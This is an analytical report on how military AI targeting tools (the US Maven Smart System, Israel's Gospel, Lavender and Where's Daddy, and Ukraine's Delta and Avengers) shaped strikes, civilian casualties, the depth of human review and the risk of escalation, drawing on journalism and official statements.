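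A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes in the same months that did not. Nobody outside the military can do this, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI. Official casualty figures don't help much either. In March 2019 US Africa Command said that more than 100 strikes since 2017 had killed no civilians, but it later admitted that a woman and a child had been killed.

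The data-analysis company Palantir now supplies Maven's main software. When asked about the Somalia analysis, it said superior technology was critical to deterrence and "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but did not address the figures.

### The vehicle at Barisha

One strike from this period is much more clearly connected to the software. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance aircraft were watching the compound. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, writes that Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, and helicopters fired on the vehicle.

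The three men inside were on their way home from work at an olive press, according to the survivor. Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo died. The survivor, Barakat, lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim that the strike had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR but never released the results.

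No public account says that Maven recommended an attack. But the commander could not have attacked a vehicle that nobody had seen, so the detection almost certainly affected whether the strike happened. The software correctly detected a vehicle on the road, but it could not determine whether the men inside were fighters, which was what mattered most. A more accurate vehicle detector would not have saved them and would probably have found them sooner.

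### The Maven Smart System

Early users saw Maven's labels in the program they already used to watch drone video. Cukor wanted one map for everything and had hoped Google would build it, but Google let its contract lapse after employees protested. Palantir's version became the Maven Smart System, which now combines about 179 data sources, including satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals. Manson describes it as a way to deliver intelligence directly to the officers who run operations, whereas the military had traditionally kept intelligence and operations separate.

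In 2020 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing Maven for targeting. Two years later it was using Maven to pass possible targets to Ukraine. Manson studied how Maven's developers divided the work between people and software in 2023 and 2024. People had held six positions in the decision cycle that could lead to an attack. Software was replacing them in three, and one position was becoming supervisory. A commander still made the final decision to strike.

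Final approval can be very quick. One officer told Manson about repeatedly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." General Christopher Donahue, who commanded the corps when it began helping Ukraine, agreed wholeheartedly with her that Maven was a weapons system. Seven years earlier, a deputy secretary of defense had approved it as a way to look through video. The military's use of Maven had since moved from labelling footage to selecting targets.

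### Seventy-two seconds

Maven is appealing because it could greatly reduce the staff needed for targeting. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who led the intelligence agency that took over much of Maven, said that a team of about 20 people at Fort Bragg had outperformed the targeting cell of about 2,000 people behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports his claim. The comparison doesn't show how many of the targets were correct, and the two teams supported very different operations.

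The corps also set itself a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, counting decisions to either choose or dismiss a target. Based on a 2025 speech by Whitworth, Airwars presents this as something Maven can already do, but an official's description of a capacity doesn't show that staff have kept up that rate in a war.

For a team of 20, the goal means each person makes 50 decisions per hour, or one every 72 seconds. If two people must agree on every decision, each person has 36 seconds per decision.

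Those averages could hide a lot of variation. Suppose the software suggests 1,000 targets and staff dismiss 900 of them in 20 seconds each. That takes five of the team's 20 working hours and leaves 15 hours for the other 100, or nine minutes per target. If they accept nearly everything, they have little more than a minute for each decision to attack. A commander who wants to know whether the checks are real should therefore ask how long staff spend on the targets they approve, which is much more informative than the overall rate of decisions.

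Nine minutes may be plenty for a tank in open desert but far too little for a house in a town. The military can use the labour it saves to check each target more carefully, or it can cut staff, ask for more targets, or do both.

### Iraq and Syria, February 2024

The first strikes that the US military publicly linked to Maven took place on the night of 2–3 February 2024. A drone had killed three Americans at a base in Jordan, and the United States responded by attacking more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, including command centres, rocket launchers and supply sites of Iranian-backed militias. Later that month Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped identify "where there might be threats". In this account, people chose what to bomb after the software suggested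 where to look.

One of the missiles or bombs hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence. When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to the mistake, a spokesperson first said there was no indication of AI "at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the military had no way of knowing whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

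The two statements can't both be fully relied on, because investigators who cannot tell whether Maven helped to select the target cannot rule it out. Supporters of Maven told Manson that it could improve accountability, because it tags every piece of data and lets an investigator trace each step. That would be an advantage over paper records and telephone calls, but only if investigators use it. Airwars, which has reviewed hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm, says none of them has examined the technology used to choose the target.

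Maven had no visible part in the decision to retaliate, which followed from the deaths in Jordan. Maven may have affected how many targets were ready for attack that night, although analysts could have found fixed targets such as command centres without AI.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. CENTCOM announced that American forces had hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Manson put the total at about 6,000 after ten days and more than 12,000 by early April. In March, during the war, the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System a "program of record", a status that brings long-term funding. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, writes that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in the war.

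Computer vision helped find objects in images. Maven also used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, which was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use. Manson told Bateman that language models were speeding up the work around a decision, not finding targets in pictures. People made the final decisions. CENTCOM said its AI tools helped generate "points of interest", and its commander said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds.

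Whether AI increased the number of strikes depends partly on when the targets were found. The first day's strikes averaged one target every 86 seconds. That pace may not have required automation, because a military that plans a war for months can prepare its first target list before the war starts, and most bases, radars and factories don't move. The pace then fell to roughly 560 targets a day over the next nine days, as one would expect if much of the first day's list was ready in advance. Militaries also launched large opening attacks before Maven existed. In January 1991 the coalition against Iraq flew more than 2,000 sorties in the first 24 hours of its air campaign, though a sortie is one flight by one aircraft and may hit several targets or none.

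AI could make a larger difference to strikes on targets that move or that nobody knew about before the war, such as a missile launcher driving between hiding places. Faster analysis very likely made some of these strikes possible. The number is unknown because CENTCOM hasn't published what share of targets it found after the war began or how long it took to attack them.

The claim that Maven supported almost every strike doesn't show how much AI contributed to the strikes. If every headquarters uses Maven as its map, Maven supports every strike, including an attack on a base that analysts identified ten years earlier. Manson herself told Hendrix that the pace of the first day "doesn't have to be because of AI".

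If aircraft and munitions were the tightest constraint in Iran, better analysis mostly changed which targets American forces hit. Airwars found that American and Israeli forces struck far more sites in the first days of the war than in any other recent campaign by either country. Software may not be the reason, because a government that had decided on a very large war would have sent more aircraft as well as more software.

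### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). It was the deadliest reported strike of the war (95.5 WSB, *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, 2026).

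That first headline overstates what investigators concluded. Erfan's article relays a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, in which officials described an internal Pentagon review that blamed several failures together:

- Intelligence about the site was wrong, and the satellite imagery was out of date.
- Staffing cuts had weakened the office responsible for protecting civilians.
- Staff relied too much on AI for work that had once taken human analysts hours.

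Other reports describe unheeded warnings. According to Bloomberg's sources, American records listed the site as a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. An analyst noticed in 2019 that it was a school, but recorded this in a program that did not feed the official target database. *Обо всем знали* (2026), the Russian state-run outlet InoSMI's translation of American reporting, also describes an analyst's comment that nobody acted on. Sgourdou (2026), writing in Greek for HuffPost, relays a CNN report that military personnel ignored warnings about old information in the database.

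These explanations are compatible, but AI's role differs greatly between them. If the correction never reached the database, even a careful officer or a perfect program would have identified the site as a naval facility. If the database displayed a warning that its information was old, people overrode it, which is the opposite of automation bias. AI made the error more likely only if staff in a slower process would have rechecked the site and noticed the school. The review's reference to over-reliance suggests that investigators thought so, but the public accounts do not specify which check staff skipped or what the software showed them.

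The United States has made a similar mistake without AI. In May 1999 an American bomber destroyed part of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. American databases still listed the embassy at its old address, and the attack went ahead even though an intelligence officer had questioned the target.

AI can still make such errors more frequent by increasing the number of targets. Suppose one in every 1,000 entries in a target database is out of date in a way that would lead a strike to kill civilians. A force that strikes 100 entries has about a 10% chance of hitting at least one of the outdated ones, and this rises to about 63% if it strikes 1,000. Its staff would have to check each target more carefully to keep the overall risk the same, but a fast campaign leaves them less time to do so.

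Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the charge of over-reliance, because people can rely too much on a program that works as intended, especially if it presents a ten-year-old label as clearly as one from that morning.

In July, Democratic and other lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation into the strike, as Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. They had reason to complain, because the investigation had sat with a military command for months while leaders held off ordering a standard review of the intelligence, according to *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026), a CNN story reprinted by Egypt Independent. The Pentagon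 had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Until it does, the claim that AI contributed to the deaths rests on what unnamed officials told reporters.

### The case for faster analysis

The military's supporters argue that people make terrible mistakes when they lack information, and that Maven gives them more of it. Cukor had seen American forces in Afghanistan fail to keep basic records of where bombs had exploded. The Cipher Brief's *Guns Don't Kill People and Neither Do Robots Yet* describes his belief that the country has a moral duty to protect its troops by using data better. A colleague who witnessed American forces attack their own side in 2011 told Manson that an algorithm "would never have taken that shot".

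The strongest example is a strike that did not use Maven. In August 2021, during the withdrawal from Kabul, an American drone killed ten civilians, seven of them children. A member of the Maven team later wrote that they would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. The US Air Force's review gives this claim some support, because it found that a child was visible in the footage about two minutes before the launch and that the people watching had missed the child. Software that reliably marked children could have stopped the strike.

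But analysts had also followed an aid worker's car for hours and wrongly concluded that he was preparing a bomb. A program that labelled his car and the containers he loaded would not have corrected that belief, and might have made the case against him look more complete. Better detection helps when people have overlooked something, but much less when they have misunderstood what they saw, as may also have happened at Barisha.

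The second part of the military's case is that a person always decides. This is true of Maven, where commanders approve the strikes. US policy is vaguer and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) lists what lawmakers should ask the Pentagon about AI in targeting and protections for civilians.

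The US military has not published how often officers reject the software's recommendations or how long they spend on each, the figures that would best show whether their approval is a genuine check. If officers reject one recommendation in five and spend longer on the doubtful ones, they are checking. If they accept 999 in 1,000 after a few seconds each, either the software is extraordinarily good or they have stopped checking, and only a later review of the targets could show which.

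### The decision for war and its spread

Maven was used in the war, but no public evidence connects it to the decision to attack Iran. Maven helps officers find and attack targets, whereas the decision to go to war was made by political leaders who had been in conflict with Iran for decades. The United States and Israel had also bombed Iran in June 2025, so the idea of attacking the country did not have to come from Maven.

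Maven could have indirectly influenced the decision to go to war. A president who expects to destroy thousands of targets quickly may think that a war will be short and cheap, and so be more willing to start one. American forces had also reportedly used Maven when they captured the president of Venezuela in January 2026, and an easy success can encourage another attempt. This is plausible, but showing that it happened would require records of what Trump's advisers told him about AI, or testimony from those present. Confidence in aircraft, missiles and Israeli intelligence could have had the same effect.

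Manson warned in March against thinking that striking many targets is all a war requires. By April, American forces had struck more than 12,000 targets and had not achieved their government's aims. A system that keeps supplying targets makes it easier to continue such a campaign, and to move on to less important sites when the important ones are gone. To test whether this happened in Iran, researchers would need to see how the types of target changed from week to week.

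The Minab strike is the most obvious case in which a targeting error could have widened the war. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told the UN in March that it was a "calculated, phased assault". He had a clear interest in saying so, but his words also fit Chivvis and Kavanagh's warning that governments may treat an adversary's malfunction as deliberate. There is no public evidence that the strike on the school led Iran to attack anything it would otherwise have spared. It came on the first day of a full-scale war, when Iran already had ample reason to retaliate.

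Palantir and other supporters also claim that such technology prevents wars by deterring adversaries. The war with Iran is a poor test of that claim, because the side with Maven attacked first.

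## Israel's intelligence databases and the supply of targets in Gaza

The American military has never disclosed how carefully officers check Maven's suggestions. Israeli intelligence officers who used similar software in Gaza have described their checks to journalists, though they spoke anonymously and the Israeli military denies much of what they said.

The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led militants attacked southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took more than 250 hostages. By February 2025, more than 50,000 people had died in Gaza and Lebanon, according to health ministries there. Three Israeli programs have drawn most of the attention.

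| Program | Main inputs | Output | What people then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gospel | Drone footage, intercepted communications, other surveillance | Buildings and other structures that may have a military use | An analyst decides whether the structure is a target |
| Lavender | Data on people's contacts, phones and addresses | A score for how likely a person is to be a militant | Officers set the score that makes someone a potential target |
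| Where's Daddy | Phone locations | An alert when a marked person enters a place, often the family home | An officer marks the house for attack |

Human Rights Watch (2024) examined all three but could not document when or where the military used them, or how much other intelligence went into each strike.

### Gospel and the number of targets

Israel's armed forces, the IDF, first used Gospel in 2021 (IDF 2024). The IDF says the program suggests structures for an analyst to research. The analyst must examine the basis for each suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander then decides whether to strike. According to press reports that Human Rights Watch reviewed, the targets included tunnels, the homes of suspected militants and "power targets", which are civilian buildings that Israel attacked to shock people into putting pressure on Hamas.

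Aviv Kochavi, who led the military until January 2023, gave the best-known figures for the rise in targets. He said that Israel used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its new system produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. These figures compare a peacetime rate with a wartime one, so the 700-fold increase they imply is misleading. In the 2014 war, before Gospel, Israel struck 5,000 to 6,000 targets in 51 days, or about 100 a day.

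By mid-December 2023 Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). Excluding a week-long truce, that is roughly 350 a day, about three times the 2014 rate. Israel was also fighting a much larger war than in 2014, with different aims, so Gospel can't explain the whole increase.

### Lavender and the twenty-second check

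Lavender scores people. The fullest description comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew-language site Local Call that draws on six intelligence officers. The program works roughly like this:

1. The military supplies data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.
2. The program learns which characteristics they share.
3. It searches for the same characteristics in data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people and gives almost everyone a score from 1 to 100.
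4. Officers choose the score above which a person becomes a potential target.

A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes suspicious characteristics such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. If Lavender uses characteristics like these, they are less informative in wartime, because civilians who flee bombing also change addresses and lose phones.

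Four of the officers said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people. According to the investigation, the army had used it only as an auxiliary tool until about two weeks into the war, when staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand. They judged 90% to be affiliated with Hamas, and the army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

If 10% of 37,000 people were wrongly marked, that would be 3,700 mistakes. The true number could be higher, because the sample tested the program at a particular cut-off score. One senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". Suppose that 10% of the 20,000 people with the highest scores are not militants, but 30% of the next 17,000 are not. A sample from the first group would show 90% accuracy, but the full list would contain 7,100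 mistakes. B. said that lowering the cut-off also brought in police and civil defence workers.

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly confirming that the person was male, since the armed groups have no women members. He said the most common error occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son or brother, which this check could not catch.

The 20-second figure describes how one officer, B., checked suspected junior militants. It excludes the separate estimate of civilian harm, and another officer said it was worth taking time to check a senior commander, so the figure can't be treated as the average for every Israeli strike. But B. did dozens of these checks a day, so even if only some teams worked this way, they could have approved a great many attacks.

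The Israeli military rejects this account. It told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database", not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack, and that it used no AI system to predict whether a person is a terrorist. That second claim is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 lecture in which Unit 8200's head of AI described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes that this tool was Lavender or a program built on the same technology.

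### Where's Daddy and the evacuation map

Where's Daddy affects where and when an attack happens, and therefore who else dies. A militant is easy to locate at home in the evening, but he is usually with his family. The officers said the army bombed suspected militants at home as a first option, and sometimes destroyed a house after the man had left because nobody had checked again before the attack. The military "outright rejects" any claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military has a tool with this function but did not confirm further technical details.

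The group also examined a program whose stated purpose, monitoring evacuation, sounds protective. After Israel ordered everyone in northern Gaza to leave, officers tracked departures on a map that divided the territory into 620 blocks, coloured by how many residents had left. The map relied on location data from more than a million phones. Officers told journalists that the military used it to help decide what it could do in each area and which weapons to use.

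A program that estimates how many people remain in a block by counting active phones can undercount them when batteries die. Israel had cut Gaza's power lines, and many people could not charge their phones. If a block's active phones fall from 1,000 to 200, most residents may have left, or they may all still be there, many with dead phones. A commander who assumes that most have left may choose a larger bomb, even though the program has never suggested a target.

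### From a phone call to a target list

The tools furthest from combat were ordinary commercial services. The Associated Press (AP) investigation *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) found that the military used Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages. Analysts could then cross-check the results with Israel's own targeting systems.

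A month earlier, +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*, produced with Local Call and the Guardian, had reported that the air force unit managing the "target bank" was an Azure customer. In the first year of the war, translation made up about half of the military's monthly use of Microsoft's AI services, and OpenAI's GPT-4 about a quarter.

By March 2024, the army's use of the services had risen to nearly 200 times its level in the week before the attack, according to AP, and to 64 times its level in the month before, according to +972. The different baselines probably explain most of the gap between the two figures. Both are large partly because use started from a low level, since the army had begun buying GPT-4 only in August 2023. The leaked documents do not show what each unit did with the services.

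A translation error could reach a target list in a few steps. Software turns an intercepted Arabic call into text and translates it into Hebrew. An analyst searches thousands of these texts for suspicious phrases, and a match goes into someone's profile. According to AP, an officer must take an extra step to hear the original audio or read the translated transcript. The military says an Arabic speaker is supposed to check translations, but one intelligence officer told AP he had seen targeting mistakes based on bad machine translation.

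He said the software once chose the wrong meaning of an Arabic word that can mean either "payment" or the grip of a grenade launcher. The person checking the translation missed the mistake at first, and people discussing payments could have ended up on a target list. The officer happened to be there and caught it. This is a single anonymous account of an error that someone corrected.

Microsoft first reported in May 2025 finding "no evidence to date" that the Israeli military had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, according to Fortune. The company acknowledged that it can't see how customers use its software on their own servers. This seriously limits the finding, because about a third of the military's purchases were for systems isolated from the internet.

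In August the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was storing vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the calls had helped officers prepare air strikes. A senior Microsoft source said the company had told Israeli officials not to use its systems to identify targets for lethal strikes, according to extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

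Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced to employees that it had disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) said the company did so because it does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. He did not say that Azure had contributed to any strike. GeekWire reported that Microsoft kept providing cybersecurity services to Israel, and Unit 8200 reportedly planned to move its data to Amazon's cloud. If it did, Microsoft's decision may have done little more than delay the unit.

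### Software or orders

Some argue that the software drove the scale of the bombing by producing targets faster than people could examine them. Others blame commanders, who decided how sure officers had to be about a target and how many civilians they could kill. Two of +972's sources said that the army initially allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The military denies using fixed numbers and says it assesses every strike individually.

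There is good evidence that orders mattered. The New York Times' *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* reported that Israel severely weakened its safeguards for civilians. B. said that when the limit on civilian deaths fell from 15 to five, it became "really difficult for us to attack", and that commanders then raised it again. If B.'s account is right, the limit must have had a large effect, because the software was the same throughout.

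Commanders' demand for targets also shaped how officers used the software. B. recalled superiors shouting for more targets. Another officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

But the new orders would have been hard to carry out without software. Israel had not routinely tracked junior militants before the war, and in earlier wars it approved an attack on an individual only after a long investigation. Abraham, the journalist who wrote +972's first report on Gospel, named both looser rules and AI-generated targets as likely causes of the destruction.

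It makes little sense to choose between the software and the rules, as an invented example shows. Suppose analysts can prepare 50 targets a day by hand and 500 with software. Strict rules allow attacks on 10 of the people the analysts find each day, and loose rules allow attacks on 400.

| | Targets prepared by hand | Targets prepared with software |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules | 10 strikes a day | 10 strikes a day |
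| Loose rules | 50 strikes a day | 400 strikes a day |

The software adds 350 strikes a day under loose rules but none under strict rules. Most of the 400 strikes required both the software and the loose rules, so either can rightly be blamed for them.

The army probably chose to keep its checks very short, since it could have checked more thoroughly by bombing more slowly. At 20 seconds each, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At an hour each, 200 analysts working 60 hours a week would need about three weeks. RUSI, a British defence institute, describes a targeting directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts. An hour may not be enough to establish that someone is a militant, but an analyst could do far more in that time than check for a male voice.

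The officers' accounts also leave it unclear how much of the bombing followed from Lavender's lists. The army reportedly approved the lists' automatic use about two weeks into the war, but one officer, E., said mass attacks on junior militants took place only in the first week or two. If both are right, the approval came just as those attacks were ending. Another officer said the tracking list grew to tens of thousands a few weeks later, which would give Lavender a much larger role. Settling this would require the military's records of individual strikes.

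### Whether the tools merely assist

In *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making*, Nadibaidze suggests that Israel's military may have intended Gospel and Lavender as databases but apparently used them to validate targets. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) challenge the idea that such systems are benign because they only help people decide. They compare Israel's reported use of AI with the joint targeting cycle, the process by which a force sets objectives, develops targets, chooses weapons, assigns units, attacks and assesses the result. They conclude that the software is increasingly involved in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which could limit or even exclude meaningful human judgement in legally significant decisions.

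The case study relies on reported use, so it can't independently confirm what the officers said. But the military's description supports part of the argument. The IDF says Gospel directs an analyst's research towards certain structures. An analyst who examines each suggestion properly can reject a bad one, but the program has still influenced which buildings the analyst considers.

If Lavender picked out thousands of junior militants whom nobody had been tracking, as B. said, it changed who was on the target list rather than just helping analysts find the same targets sooner. The IDF comes close to claiming that its tools only save time when it says they provide no intelligence that analysts could not otherwise have obtained. But without Lavender, analysts might have had no reason to look up these militants' records.

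The IDF's best argument for these tools is that they prevent mistakes. It told AP that they "make more targets faster, but not at the expense of accuracy", and had often helped reduce civilian casualties. This could be true of some strikes, for example when combined records show that a family has moved into a former weapons store. In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, RUSI accepts that machine learning could in theory make analysts much more accurate, but finds no sign of a process for correcting the model during operations. The IDF has not published error rates or a comparison with strikes planned by hand.

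### A war already under way

Gaza offers strong evidence that targeting software affected strikes. The Israeli military and its critics agree that the software produced more targets faster, and they disagree mainly about how well people checked those targets and who died as a result. The evidence on translation and cloud storage is thinner. It shows a plausible route from these services to an attack and includes a few first-hand accounts, but no count of affected strikes.

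The evidence for a change of use is mixed. Gospel's purpose was to find targets from the start, and Sariel's book had proposed a "target machine" two years before the war, so the word "database" poorly describes what these programs were for. Lavender is a better example of a change, if the officers are right that the army first used it as one aid among several and later treated its output almost as an order. The program itself may not have changed. Staff who follow such an order are obeying a procedure rather than showing automation bias.

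The case provides much less evidence about escalation between states. The fighting began with an attack by Hamas, which is not a state, and Israel's leaders had decided on a very large war before Lavender's lists came into general use. No public evidence shows that another government entered the conflict, or stayed out of it, because of Israel's software. Israel also used AI to find targets in Lebanon, where it fought Hezbollah, an armed group backed by Iran. Israel's strikes on Hezbollah's command network helped it avoid the catastrophic escalation that some experts had predicted, according to an essay in The Cipher Brief. That is a reason not to assume that faster targeting always widens a war, although Hezbollah's restraint may have resulted more from its heavy losses than from how Israel found its targets.

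## Ukraine, where allies supply intelligence but do not fight

Ukraine is a much harder test than Gaza of the claim that support systems make wars spread. Since 2022 the United States has helped Ukraine find Russian troops, ships and ammunition, often using AI, and Russia has the world's largest nuclear arsenal. By December 2026 Russia and NATO had not gone to war. That might be because the support was safe, but there are other possible reasons.

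### From a shared map to a fire mission

Ukraine also has targeting software of its own. Suppose a drone crew sees a Russian howitzer. The attack could go like this, although units combine the programs in different ways:

1. The crew marks the howitzer on Delta, a shared digital map of friendly and enemy positions.
2. GIS Arta, which journalists nicknamed "Uber for artillery", compares the howitzer's position with those of nearby guns and mortars and offers the job to a unit within range.
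3. The gunners use Kropyva, a mapping program for tablets, to calculate how to aim.
4. An officer approves the attack, the gunners fire, and the drone crew watches where the shells land.

Most of this needs no AI. Kropyva calculates ballistics, and GIS Arta can match guns to targets largely by position and range. Ukrainian programmers and volunteers began building such tools after fighting broke out in the Donbas in 2014, years before armies used modern image recognition in combat. Much of the time the tools save comes from connecting people who once passed coordinates by radio.

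AI helps mainly with the first step. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, the Avengers platform analyses more than 100,000 video streams a month inside Delta and identifies 70% of Russian military equipment in real time. The ministry also says AI can save analysts up to 90% of the time they spend searching images. These are the ministry's own figures, and it gives no rate of false alarms. If each stream produced one false alarm, staff would need to dismiss about 3,300 a day.

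Delta also supplies most of the images that developers use to train Avengers, so soldiers who use the map to follow the battlefield also produce data for a targeting tool. The ministry now calls Delta a "combat system". Some of this work is defensive. More than 100 Ukrainian companies can train models on government data that is mainly about detecting and intercepting drones and other aerial targets.

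Outsiders can't tell how many extra strikes this software has made possible. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang warn in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024) that such a system's role in a particular attack is difficult to identify without privileged access. In early 2024 Ukraine's gunners were rationing shells, so finding more targets would have done little to increase artillery fire. Katrina Manson estimated that by 2026 Ukraine and Russia were each making about four million drones a year. With that many weapons, faster detection can lead to many more attacks.

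### The partnership in Wiesbaden

In March 2025 Adam Entous of The New York Times revealed how closely American officers had worked with Ukraine's army at a US base in Wiesbaden, Germany. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a study for the US Army War College, uses his investigation to trace the partnership. More than 300 staff from the 18th Airborne Corps headquarters arrived in early 2022, and Ukrainian generals visited a month later. The two sides then formed Task Force Dragon, whose analysts sent Ukraine the coordinates and priority of Russian positions but did not reveal the sources of this intelligence.

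Some of those locations came from Maven, the American targeting software. Manson told Bateman that its algorithms were at first not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The Americans gathered more satellite images, pressed technology companies to retrain the algorithms overnight, and used the long Russian column outside Kyiv as training data. Eventually, the Ukrainians sometimes attacked a target only seconds after the Americans detected it.

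*Command & Deploy*, David's review of Manson's book, recounts that Ukraine used Maven with HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, to hit ammunition and fuel depots in 2022. A year later, upgrades helped Ukraine find mobile missile launchers and radars, and a Ukrainian officer told Manson that the impact "was huge". But Kyiv Independent's *NYT*, an April 2024 summary of New York Times reporting, describes mixed results and the difficulty of getting "21st-century data into 19th-century trenches". Both accounts could be right, because a headquarters can plan a strike on a depot that doesn't move, while soldiers in a trench may have no secure way to receive the data.

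Ukraine decided whether to attack. The Americans avoided the word "target", calling a Russian position a "point of interest" and an aircraft a "track of interest". Jones calls this "linguistic gymnastics" and explains that the rules were meant to lower the risk of Russian retaliation against NATO.

That division of labour also left Ukraine free to make decisions that the United States might have opposed. During a routine call in April 2022, American naval officers identified a ship as the Moskva, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Ukraine soon sank it with missiles. American officials were angry and alarmed because Ukraine had not told them of its plan, but they kept sharing the locations of Russian ships, which were firing missiles at Ukraine.

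Software now helps staff decide what intelligence to share as well as what to look for. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a tool that tracks the rules on disclosing intelligence to foreign partners, includes a policy library powered by a language model, and automatically sends out material cleared for release. Automatic sharing could get a warning to an ally sooner, but it could also send an ally something the government meant to withhold, although no such case has been publicly reported.

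### How the limits moved

The Biden administration wanted to help Ukraine without fighting Russia, so it restricted the intelligence it shared. Jones shows how officials relaxed the restrictions as the war changed.

| Date | What the United States did |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | Shared intelligence on Russian movements, usually within 30 to 60 minutes of receiving it |
| April 2022 | Allowed intelligence for attacks on Russian forces in occupied Donbas and Crimea |
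| October 2022 | Shared the locations of ships beyond Crimea's territorial waters and let the CIA support drone strikes on the port of Sevastopol |
| May 2024 | Let Ukraine use American weapons against forces across the border from Kharkiv |
| September 2024 | Let the CIA help plan a drone attack on an ammunition depot at Toropets, 290 miles (about 470 km) inside Russia |

For the drone attack on the depot at Toropets, CIA officers described the depot's weak points, calculated how many drones Ukraine would need and charted their flight paths. A European intelligence chief had already called NATO officials in Wiesbaden "part of the kill chain now."

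The intelligence partnership was first used for warnings and general information, and later for planning attacks. Officials approved each step, usually because Ukraine's needs had changed, so the software did not move into combat use by itself. Some limits lasted longer than others. The White House would not share the locations of the most senior Russian leaders, but the United States reportedly did share those of mobile headquarters, and Ukraine killed Russian generals there.

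The limits kept changing under President Trump. In October 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that he had approved intelligence for strikes on energy sites deep inside Russia. Other parts of the partnership were weakening. That December Entous published a second investigation, about the partnership's "unraveling", which he discussed in CSIS's *Adam Entous on U.S.-Ukraine Relations in 2025* (2026). But SAG-U, the American-led group that replaced Task Force Dragon, was still working in April 2026. The *Weekly Ukraine Insights Bulletin* (2026), which it produces with the NATO training command NSATU, directs staff to a Maven language-model tool for searching lessons from the war.

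### The pause of March 2025

In March 2025 the Trump administration stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine to press it to negotiate. *US intelligence sharing pause affects Russian aerial strikes warnings, NYT reports* (Kyiv Independent) dates the pause to 5 March, while *U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Ukraine Suspension and Restoration* (Okrainec, 2025) dates it to 3 March. Sharing resumed on 11 March, after Ukraine agreed to a 30-day ceasefire. The pause was a rough natural experiment that lets researchers see what happens when an ally withdraws one kind of support.

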